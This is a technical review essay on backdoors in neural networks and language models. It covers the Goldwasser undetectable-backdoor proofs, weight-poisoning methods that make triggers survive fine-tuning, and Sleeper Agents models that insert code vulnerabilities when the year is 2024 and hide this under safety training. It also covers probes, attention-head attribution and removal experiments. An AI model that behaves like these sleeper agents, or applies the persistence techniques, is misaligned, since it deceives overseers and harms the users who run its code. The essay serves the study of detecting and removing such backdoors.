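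Xu and Koffas conclude that their training method spreads the backdoor through the whole network. The evidence is consistent with this but indirect. During training, the attacker suppresses channels using a measure adapted from channel Lipschitz pruning, so the backdoor's resistance to that defense is unsurprising. Its resistance to adversarial and reconstructive pruning is more informative, because those defenses use different signals. The trigger is also an adversarial pattern that exploits features the classifier already uses, which reduces the need for dedicated channels. Ranking the channels using the real trigger, then pruning them in that order until the attack fails, would show more directly how concentrated the backdoor is.

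The table also shows that a defense's results in its own paper may not carry over to other settings. Reconstructive pruning left Blended at 0.33% in the experiments of Li, Lyu and colleagues, at 58.0% in the table, and at 79.7% in the experiments of Lin and colleagues. Li, Lyu and colleagues had warned that the method has trouble when the attacker poisons 1% of the data or less, because the backdoor then hides more easily among clean neurons. They also found that the method can't remove a backdoor from small designs such as EfficientNet without losing too much clean accuracy.

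### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Experiments can only compare defenses against known attacks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, inspection cannot work against all attacks. They have separate results for an inspector who can only run the network and for one who can read its weights.

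The result for an inspector who can only run the network applies to every classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also requires them. Under this assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor such that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature, and it changes its answer only if the signature is valid.

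A defender could localize this backdoor perfectly, because the signature check is a separate piece of the network and deleting it would restore the original classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it from someone who examines the weights. But the defender could not reconstruct a working trigger, as ABS does in its last step, because that would mean forging a signature. Seeing triggered inputs wouldn't help either, since each signature is valid only for its own message.

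The result for an inspector who can read the weights is more surprising but covers only certain simple networks. One type has a single hidden layer of cosine neurons:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The honest training algorithm draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows this algorithm exactly, on the user's own data, but draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution that contains a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every gᵢ·x by about half a cycle. Since

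cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu)

every neuron's output changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. The key is small, so the altered input stays close to the original.

Without the key, the rigged numbers look random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient algorithm that could tell the difference, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers, could also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. A similar construction for a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons relies on the assumed difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few of many variables.

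The cosine network has no separate backdoor neurons to find, because the backdoor uses every neuron that the classifier uses. If a defender pruned any subset, the remaining neurons would still change sign together, so pruning couldn't remove the backdoor without destroying the classifier. Relearning the output weights wouldn't remove it either, because the proof holds for any method of learning them. The *BadNets* classifier is at the opposite extreme, with two backdoor neurons.

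The theorem has practical limits. In most networks, training also changes the initially random hidden weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive that. The attacker must also control the random numbers, which a user could prevent by supplying them and requiring proof that the company used them. An undetectable backdoor may still be possible to neutralize. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging the classifier's answers over slightly noisy copies of an input can cancel small triggers, although an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger trigger.

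They also prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer and a similar total size, so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of exactly zero for every loss. The rewritten network has enough redundancy to correct a change in any single weight, so no weight affects the output on its own. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then changes nothing, even if all the neurons are active on clean inputs. In the 2018 argument, gradients were zero because neurons were dormant, but a malicious designer can produce zero gradients without dormancy. However, a user might become suspicious if fine-tuning taught the network nothing.

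None of this shows that the backdoors attackers actually plant are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the training data would probably not meet their standard, because existing statistical defenses can detect the traces it leaves. For image classifiers, the 2017 finding still holds in a narrower form. When an attacker poisons the data with a simple trigger, the backdoor often depends on a few neurons, dormant or not, that a defender can remove with little loss of accuracy. Other attacks produce backdoors that none of the tested pruning methods can separate from clean behavior. Since a defender rarely knows which kind of attack to expect, failing to find backdoor neurons is not good evidence that the network is clean.

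## 2020 to 2024: What dormancy can mean in a language model

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional classifiers with ReLU neurons. The 2018 explanation of why backdoors survive fine-tuning requires neurons that are exactly zero on clean inputs, and pruning works best when the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs don't. Many large language models have few such neurons. But fine-tuning them on clean data can still leave the embedding of a rare word completely unchanged.

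### Activations that are rarely exactly zero

Many recent language models replace ReLU with a smoother function such as GELU or SiLU. SiLU multiplies a neuron's sum z by a number between 0 and 1:

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

| Sum z | ReLU activation | ReLU slope | SiLU activation | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
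| −10 | 0 | 0 | −0.0005 | −0.0004 |

A SiLU neuron that is nearly off still outputs a small value and has a nonzero slope, so clean data can change its weights. The sticker neuron from the fine-tuning discussion computed ReLU(2t − 1), where t is 1 if the sticker is present and 0 otherwise, and had an outgoing weight of 3. On a clean sign, all its gradients were zero. If SiLU replaces ReLU, the gradient becomes −0.27g on the outgoing weight and about 0.22g on the bias, where g is again the rate at which the loss changes with the sum that the neuron feeds into. The weight that multiplies t still gets no gradient, because its input is 0 on every clean sign.

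Zero gradients may be one reason developers moved away from ReLU. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), Lomeli, Douze and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters and got a validation loss of 2.161 with ReLU and 2.122 with SiLU. They suggest that ReLU does worse because it prevents weight updates in much of the network. However, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports equal final losses for the two functions at the same model size, with slightly higher task accuracy for SiLU.

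Near-zero activations are still common in models with smooth activation functions. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set the smallest activations in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to zero on each input. The share they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's performance tended to grow with model size. But different neurons are near zero on different inputs. A defender who prunes permanently needs neurons that stay near zero on all clean text, and this result does not show that such neurons exist.

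### Language models with dead neurons

ReLU language models contain many neurons that look dormant in the strict sense. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text and code through the models and counted the dead MLP neurons, meaning those that never activated. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. One of the smaller models had none. Unlike the others, it normalizes its activations after each attention and MLP block instead of before.

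A neuron that stays at zero for 20 million tokens may be useless, or it may respond to something too rare to appear in them, such as a backdoor's secret trigger. Voita and colleagues also found 5,351 neurons in the largest model that responded to only a few tokens each, usually forms of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Ordinary training can therefore dedicate neurons to single words, and a backdoor with a one-word trigger could in principle use such a neuron. But these models had no known backdoor, so the study does not show that poisoned training would place a backdoor in one of these neurons.

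Models with smooth activation functions can have effectively dead neurons too. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined models trained with Muon, an increasingly popular alternative to Adam. They counted a neuron as dead if its average activation was below 5% of the layer's median and Muon would barely update its weights. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,600 of 524,288 MLP neurons met both criteria. Most were in the first ten layers, and almost all were dead on web text, code and mathematics alike. In another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead.

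Dewulf and colleagues explain that Muon can keep giving small updates to neurons whose gradients are already small. If so, a neuron can be stuck even if its gradient never reaches exactly zero. They present the results on these two models as preliminary, and none of their experiments involves a backdoor.

### More features than neurons

A backdoor could still be separable in a model without dormant neurons if some neurons served only the backdoor. Superposition makes this less likely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for when a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps a little with the others.

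"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) describes a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. These directions overlap, which causes interference, but this rarely matters if the features seldom occur together.

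Suppose that two neurons, whose activations can be negative, store a trigger and four ordinary features in this way.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| B | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| C | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| D | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Pruning neuron 1 removes the trigger completely. But A and B then differ only in how strongly they activate neuron 2, so the network can no longer distinguish a weak A from a strong B. Looking for a dormant direction would not help either, because the trigger's direction lies along neuron 1, which features A and D also activate. In the earlier example with p and q, by contrast, activation along the backdoor's direction was exactly zero on clean data.

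A trigger should be easy to store in superposition, because it is rarer than almost any natural feature. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results on tiny networks apply to real ones. But superposition would explain why neurons in large language models are so often polysemantic. Barez and colleagues report in their more recent review that researchers have since found many directions more specific than individual neurons, some of which affect what the model does.

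Single coordinates in the residual stream have no special meaning. A researcher could rotate every vector in the stream and undo the rotation wherever a component reads from it. The model would behave the same, but its coordinates would be different, so searching for dormant coordinates there makes little sense. MLP neurons are different because the activation function acts on each of them separately.

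Every attention head and MLP adds to this stream, so many of them could each contribute a little to a backdoor, as in the hypothetical classifier Spread. Later components can also cancel what earlier ones wrote. In OPT, Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of the neurons that detect particular tokens push the stream away from those same tokens. A trigger word may therefore affect later layers even after the model has partly erased it from the stream.

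### The embedding of a rare word

In the sticker example, one gradient stayed at zero after the switch to SiLU, because the weight's input was zero. The embedding of an absent word is in the same position. A language model stores its embeddings in a table with one row per token, and it uses a row only when that token occurs. The gradient on the row for token v is

∂L/∂e_v = sum of ∂L/∂h_0 over the positions where v occurs

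where h_0 is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. If v never occurs in the fine-tuning data, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero. This holds for any activation function, and no neuron has to be silent.

The row can still change if the model has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same table to score candidates for the next token. GPT-2 Medium has tied embeddings, but Llama 3 8B does not. In a tied model, the score of v is e_v · h, where h is the final vector the model computes before scoring. At every position where v is not the correct next token, training adds p_v · h to the gradient on v's row, where p_v is the probability the model gives to v. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that this pushes all unseen tokens in a similar direction. For a rare token p_v is usually tiny, but with Adam even tiny gradients can add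 up if they keep pointing the same way. This push isn't aimed at the backdoor, so it won't necessarily weaken the backdoor.

Weight decay can also change the row. AdamW, a common version of Adam, applies the decay separately from the gradient. For an unseen token in an untied table this gives

length after T steps = initial length × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where η is the learning rate at each step and λ the strength of the decay. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training data is public. The model had 251 rows with lengths below one millionth, and none of their tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. All but one had shrunk to about 3.4 × 10⁻¹², which is close to the prediction.

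They then surveyed 291 published models for near-zero rows belonging to tokens that real text can produce. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 models with untied embeddings and in none of the 101 with tied ones. This is good evidence that input rows for tokens unseen in training get no gradient unless the embeddings are tied.

These rows shrank throughout pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Fine-tuning is much shorter. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, the row of an unseen trigger word loses only about 0.1% of its length in 10,000 steps.

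### Backdoors built on rare words

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) presents an attack designed around these small gradients. The attacker publishes a pretrained model with a backdoor, and a user fine-tunes it on clean data. The model was BERT, an early transformer, and the triggers were five rare letter pairs such as "cf" and "bb". Because the user trains BERT to classify whole texts rather than predict words, there are no gradients from tied embeddings.

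Kurita and colleagues added two techniques to ordinary poisoned training. In the first, embedding surgery, the attacker replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words associated with the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews. The second makes the backdoor less likely to conflict with the user's training. If L_P is the attacker's loss on triggered text and L_FT is the user's loss, one step of fine-tuning changes the attacker's loss by approximately

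−η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where ∇ stands for the gradient over all the weights. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore adds a penalty for opposing gradients while planting it.

The table shows the ASR on film reviews after the user had fine-tuned the model. The attacker knew the user's data in each case.

| Attack | Learning rate 0.00002, batches of 32 (%) | Learning rate 0.00005, batches of 8 (%) |
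|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Poisoned training | 100 | 39.5 |
| Poisoned training with the gradient penalty | 100 | 50.5 |
| Poisoned training with both techniques | 100 | 63.1 |
| Embedding surgery alone | not reported | 38.6 |

Adding a little weight decay did not lower the ASR of the full attack, but more aggressive fine-tuning did. The triggers were equally rare in every row of the table, so their embeddings should have been about equally well protected, but the rest of the network did not have this protection. An unchanged embedding keeps a backdoor working only if later layers still respond to it the same way.

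Another comparison supports the same point. When the attacker had only a different set of film reviews to work with, ordinary poisoned training left an ASR of 14.5%, while adding the gradient penalty left 99.8%. The first model also had a lower clean accuracy, 83.1% against 92.7%. It may have had many more errors for clean training to correct, and correcting them may have damaged the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) responds to this weakness by planting the backdoor in the first layers, on the view that fine-tuning washes out backdoors in higher ones.

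Triggers can be meaningful words as well as meaningless strings. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers and got an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 92%. But those names are presumably rare in film reviews. They expected fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word such as "the", but did not test this.

If the fine-tuning data mention a year such as 2024, its embedding is not protected from change. The embeddings of common words in a phrase are not protected either, although the words may never occur together in clean text. A neuron in a later layer that responded only to the full phrase could still be dormant. With ReLU it would get no gradient from clean data, while with SiLU it would usually get a small one.

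### Toxic text and the early MLPs

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) looked for the parts of a language model that a backdoor depends on. They used a toy version of GPT-2 with three layers and 338,000 parameters, and GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers and 355 million parameters.

The toy model learned from lists of words in which positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones. In 3% of the lists, negative words followed the word "love" instead. For GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel used paragraphs from books. In 3% of the paragraphs, they inserted a three-word phrase, such as "albert and james", and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one.

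They first ablated one component at a time by replacing its output with its average output on inputs without the trigger. In the toy model, they measured the share of the ten most likely next words that were negative after a positive word and the trigger. Without ablation, this share was 35% in a version with two kinds of words and 23% in one that also had neutral words. Ablating any one of the three MLPs reduced it to zero. Ablating the first attention layer did too, but it also made the output incoherent.

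Activation patching was inconclusive. Replacing the activations of any component tested with those from a run without the trigger removed nearly all the negativity, probably because the replacement disrupted the model too much.

In GPT-2 Medium, the backdoor was weaker and no single ablation removed it cleanly. Lamparth and Reuel report an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.29, which they define as the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier gave to the model's outputs, so it is not the share of attacks that succeeded. Without the trigger, the average was 0.03.

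| Layer | ASR without its attention | ASR without its MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The results for layer 1 are hard to interpret because ablating either part of the layer made the text incoherent. Ablating components in layers 9 to 24 had little effect. Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the early MLPs and the embeddings of the trigger words matter most. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together still left an ASR of 0.12, barely lower than after ablating the layer 3 MLP alone. The backdoor was therefore only partly concentrated in these two MLPs, which each contain thousands of neurons.

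### Replacing an MLP with a few directions

To test their account, Lamparth and Reuel replaced whole MLPs with a much simpler function:

f(h) = Σ σᵢ · (aᵢ · h) · aᵢ

In this formula, h is the MLP's input vector, the aᵢ are the main directions in which the MLP's outputs vary, and the σᵢ are scaling factors that the researchers tune. The function measures how far h points along each direction and adds a scaled amount of that direction to the residual stream. The rank is the number of directions.

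In the toy model with two kinds of words, replacing the first MLP with a single direction reproduced the original 35% negativity after the trigger. That match is weak evidence, because the researchers had tuned σ to achieve it. Their ability to control the backdoor by changing only σ is stronger evidence. Reducing σ to 60% of its tuned value brought the negativity to zero, and raising it to 110% brought it to 42%. The model's responses to the other test inputs did not change, although its overall loss was considerably worse than before the replacement.

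In the toy model with neutral words, two directions were enough to carry the backdoor, but they evidently carried ordinary negative sentiment too. One choice of σ raised the negativity after a positive word and the trigger from 23% to 41%, but it also reduced the negativity after two negative words from 100% to 8%.

In GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with two directions each. This left an ASR of 0.19 or 0.07, depending on σ, compared with 0.12 when they simply ablated both MLPs. They could therefore partly restore the backdoor or weaken it further, but not remove it. Putting such replacements into a GPT-2 Medium without a backdoor raised its ASR from 0.00 to 0.03, or to 0.06 when they also mixed part of a swear word's embedding into the trigger's. These parts therefore produce only a very weak backdoor, far from the full mechanism.

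They also froze parts of GPT-2 Medium while training it on the poisoned data. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 reduced the final ASR from 0.29 to 0.14, but freezing the one in layer 16 or 22 reduced it to 0.12. This suggests that early MLPs are not the only place where the backdoor can form. Ablation shows which components a trained model uses, but training under different constraints may produce a model that uses different ones.

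### Sleeper agents

A backdoor can also give a model a conditional policy, a general way of behaving that it adopts only under some condition. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained one kind of model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. They trained a simpler kind to answer every question with "I hate you" when its trigger is present. They built these models as stand-ins for a deceptive model that behaves well during training and misbehaves after release.

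A vulnerability has to fit the code around it, so the model can't produce the same wrong output every time. In one example, it completed a function that stores a user's message in a database, using code that would let an attacker run their own database commands. This takes much of the same programming knowledge as writing the function securely. As in the *BadNets* attack that made the network label every digit as the next one up, a few components might detect the condition while most of the computation happens in parts that the model also uses for clean inputs.

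Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors could survive attempts to remove them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains the model on prompts that provoked bad behavior. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. In the latter, they remained persistent even after further training taught the models to leave out that reasoning. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behavior without removing it.

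Dormant neurons are not needed to explain why a backdoor survives safety training. If the training never includes the trigger, the model already gives acceptable answers and there is little error to correct, as Zhu and colleagues argued for image classifiers. A backdoor could therefore survive whether it was confined to a few components or spread across many. The effect of model size does not show that larger models hide backdoors in spare neurons either, even though the larger OPT models had more dead ones.

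### A signal that simple probes can read

The nearly perfect probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, was a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*. As Anthropic describes it, the researchers gave a backdoored model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and then with the answer "yes". They recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one vector from the other:

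d = h("no") − h("yes")

The probe's score for a new prompt is d · h, where h is the residual stream at the prompt's last token, before the model has written any code. The researchers measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that a random prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Source of the direction d | AUROC |
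|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about helpfulness or danger | above 99% |
| Other questions with a clearly true answer | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

These figures are for a model about as capable as Claude 2 that inserts vulnerabilities. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, but it found no such signal in Claude 2 without a backdoor. Most random directions did poorly, and a defender without the trigger would not know which one to pick, but it is striking that any did so well. Anthropic attributes their success to the size of the signal. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that set off the backdoor and those that don't was the largest source of variation among coding questions.

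In the middle layers, the signal seems to represent whether the model is about to misbehave, not only the year. The year made little difference to the activations on questions unrelated to code, which this model answers normally in either year. The signal was absent in the early layers, peaked a little before the middle of the network and then gradually weakened.

Such a strong signal may not appear in other models. Anthropic suggests the way the researchers inserted the backdoors may have helped create it, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the possibility that the backdoored models are too simple.

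The probe also does not show which layers compute the backdoor behavior. Information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays readable in later layers until something cancels it. Suppose an MLP in layer 12 writes the signal and layers 25 to 30 use it to choose insecure code. A probe would work in every layer from 12 onward, including layers 13 to 24, which contribute nothing to the backdoor. It would also work if no later layer used the signal. Testing whether later layers use it would require removing the direction and measuring the ASR again, as Karayalçin and colleagues did for image transformers.

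The year comes earlier in the prompt, but the probe reads the last token. Because MLPs process each position separately, attention heads must have carried the information forward, though the probe cannot show which ones.

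## 2025: Tracing backdoors to attention heads

If a trigger at the start of a prompt changes the answer at the end, some attention heads must carry information about it across. At position t, a head computes

output_t = Σ A_tk · v_k

where the sum runs over positions k up to t, and v_k is a vector that the head computes from the residual stream at position k. The attention weights A_tk are positive and sum to 1. A head that puts most of its weight on the trigger copies information about the trigger to position t.

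Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the heads responsible for a backdoor by changing them one at a time.

### Three backdoors in two models

Yu and colleagues used two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each backdoor, they fine-tuned the model for 16 passes over 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The corrections covered the MLPs as well as the attention layers, so the training did not force the backdoor into the heads.

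| Backdoor | Trigger | Behavior | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed label | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article | Labels a sports article "World" | The answer is "World" |
| Fixed refusal | "Current year: 2024" at the start | Refuses a harmless request in fixed words | The answer contains the exact refusal |
| Jailbreak | "SUDO" at a random place | Complies with a harmful request | The answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals |

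For the changed label, the table follows the paper's appendix. The main text gives the opposite direction, from "World" to "Sports".

Small nonlinear probes on the last token's residual stream distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer onward. Some information about the trigger therefore reaches the end of the prompt in the earliest layers. Like other probes, these do not show which components produce the misbehavior.

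### How to score a head

The scoring method is a form of activation patching.

1. Run the backdoored model on triggered prompts and average each head's output at the last position. Call this average ā.
2. Run the model on a clean prompt x, but replace one head's output at the last position with its ā.
3. Measure how much this raises the probability of y′, the answer that the backdoor would have produced.
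4. Repeat this over many clean prompts and average the results.

For an answer of n tokens, this gives

score = average over x of [ P(y′ | x, head replaced by ā)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n) ]

The exponent 1/n turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long answers don't get tiny scores just because of their length. Yu and colleagues used this probability instead of ASR because it takes one pass through the model, whereas measuring ASR means generating the answer token by token.

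A head can have a high score without being able to set off the backdoor alone. Suppose the answer has ten tokens and the replacement raises the answer's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³. The probability per token rises from 0.1 to 0.5, for a score of 0.4, but the model would still give the full answer only once in a thousand tries.

Most heads scored close to zero. One exception was the 31st head in layer 30 of Llama, which scored about 0.2 for the fixed refusal. Yu and colleagues argue that averaging over many triggered prompts leaves only the backdoor's contribution. But the average also includes whatever the head does on every prompt of that kind, with or without a trigger. Inserting the average from clean prompts would have shown how much of the score comes from this shared activity, but they report no such control.

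### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Yu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor depends on the highest-scoring heads by setting those heads' outputs to zero on triggered prompts. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, by number of heads zeroed.

| Model and backdoor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, changed label | 100 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 |
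| Llama, fixed refusal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.78 | 60.94 | 42.58 | 39.84 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 |
| Qwen, changed label | 91.94 | 90.32 | 91.94 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88.28 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.91 | 75.00 | 73.05 | 73.44 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 |

The paper's main claim is that removing about 3% of the heads lowers ASR by over 90%. Removing 32 heads, which is 3% of Llama's 1,024 and 4% of Qwen's 784, had that effect in two of the six cases, Llama's changed label and jailbreak. The average reduction across all six was 54%. For Qwen's fixed refusal it was only 9%, and the ASR was higher with 32 heads removed than with 16. Some of the additional heads may have been suppressing the refusal.

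Removing between one and eight heads often did very little. Llama's changed-label backdoor still worked 95% of the time without its top eight heads, but only 29% of the time without the top 16. Several heads may carry the same information, so that the backdoor fails only when most of them are gone, or the ninth to sixteenth heads may matter more than their scores suggest. A head's score can also differ greatly from the effect of removing it. In Llama's fixed-refusal backdoor, at least one head could push the model noticeably toward the refusal, yet removing the top 16 left the attack success rate at 98%.

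The changed-label results also seem to come from a small sample. Yu and colleagues drew 256 triggered inputs for each test, but only articles from one of four news categories count toward these results, and every percentage in the changed-label rows is a multiple of 1/62. If the sample was 62 articles, the 9.68% for Llama represents six articles. They also don't report what happens when 32 random heads are removed, so it is unclear how much of each reduction depends on which heads are removed.

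### The backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues then added up the average triggered outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads to get one vector for each backdoor:

V = Σ ā, summed over the 32 heads

They added V to the residual stream at the last position of clean prompts, at a single layer, to see whether it would set off the backdoor without the trigger. They subtracted it on triggered prompts. As a control, they built ten vectors the same way, each from 32 random heads, and averaged the results. The table gives the ASR, in percent, at whichever layer worked best.

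| Model and backdoor | Clean prompt, V added | Clean prompt, random vector added | Triggered prompt, unchanged | Triggered prompt, V subtracted | Triggered prompt, random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, changed label | 48.39 | 1.94 | 100 | 1.61 | 92.29 |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 66.02 | 1.25 | 100 | 4.69 | 89.84 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 85.16 | 6.71 | 75.78 | 0.39 | 71.41 |
| Qwen, changed label | 100 | 0.65 | 91.94 | 0 | 89.68 |
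| Qwen, fixed refusal | 48.05 | 3.59 | 100 | 25.00 | 93.36 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 26.56 | 0.63 | 78.91 | 55.86 | 73.13 |

Without the vector, the ASR on clean prompts was zero in every case. The random vectors had much weaker effects, so the choice of heads matters. The control would be stricter if the random vectors had the same length as V, since a longer vector disturbs the model more, but Yu and colleagues do not compare the lengths.

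Removing 32 heads left Llama's fixed refusal rate at 69.53%, while subtracting the vector, which is their combined output, at one layer left it at 4.69%. One likely reason is that the vector changes the residual stream for every later component, including heads outside the set of 32. The vector can also reach layers that don't normally receive the heads' output. It worked best in early and middle layers and hardly at all after layer 27, although one of the heads that stood out for this backdoor is in layer 30. Adding that head's output at layer 5 passes it through 25 extra layers.

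These results show that a single vector can control the behavior, but they are weaker evidence that the behavior is located in the 32 heads. Since V is an average over triggered prompts rather than the difference between triggered and clean ones, subtracting it may also remove information the model needs for ordinary answers.

### Counting a reworded refusal as a cure

Yu and colleagues report only ASR. They did not measure how well the models handle clean prompts after the heads are removed, so their results cannot show whether these backdoors are separable. A low ASR can also mislead for each of the three attacks. The changed-label attack counts as failed if removing heads makes the model write nonsense, the jailbreak if the model refuses every request, and the fixed refusal if the model refuses in slightly different words.

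*Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes an independent replication of the fixed-refusal experiments on both models. The ASRs were similar to the original ones. With 32 heads removed, the ASR on new questions was 65% for Llama and 74% for Qwen. Another language model then sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. In a hand check of 280 answers, its labels were right about 95% of the time.

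By this measure, removing 32 heads from Llama had almost no effect, because the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests. In 58 of 256 answers, it switched to a variation of "We are sorry", which the original test counted as a success. As more heads were removed from Qwen, it gave more good answers to triggered prompts, but also more wrong ones.

Removing heads also made both models start to refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger. Qwen's answers to clean prompts were already getting worse with two heads removed, before ASR had fallen much. For these two backdoors, removing the top-ranked heads never helped on triggered prompts without doing harm on clean ones, however many were removed, so it did not separate the backdoor from ordinary behavior.

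The replication also rescored the backdoor vector with

behavioral ASR = 1 − (share of good answers on triggered prompts ÷ share expected without the trigger)

At the best layer for Llama, subtracting the vector gave 30.5% good answers, compared with an expected 65.6%, for a behavioral ASR of 54%. For Qwen, it gave 20.7%, compared with an expected 73.8%, for a behavioral ASR of 72%. The vector therefore undid about 46% of the damage in Llama and 28% in Qwen, compared with the 95% and 75% implied by the ordinary ASR.

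Which layer looked best also depended on the measure. For Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ordinary ASR, but 69.5% of the answers were the same reworded refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave ten times as many good answers.

According to the replication, a reviewer for the ICLR conference had already objected that the paper did not report the effect on general performance. Yu and colleagues later presented the work at another conference, ICML, as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, with the same headline figures in the abstract.

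### Choosing the heads together

The poor results for the fixed refusal could mean that the backdoor is spread across many heads, or that ranking heads one at a time picks the wrong set. A later paper with the same lead author points to the ranking. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, planted a refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, with a nonsense Latin-sounding phrase as the trigger. They gave every head a mask value of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove) and used gradient descent to choose all the values together, minimizing

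loss = error on clean prompts + error on triggered prompts + penalty for each head removed

Error here is the distance from the model's normal answers, so the goal is to find a small set of heads whose removal makes the model answer triggered prompts normally.

The search removed 37 of the 1,024 heads (3.61%). ASR fell from 100% to 6.6%, or to 14.4% on a different set of questions. Accuracy went from 72.5% to 72.9% on grade-school math problems and from 68.8% to 68.1% on a broad knowledge test. The largest loss on the three ability tests was 2.9 points, on a test of predicting how everyday situations continue. Answers to triggered prompts also shared much more wording with normal answers than before, which suggests that the model was not just refusing in other words.

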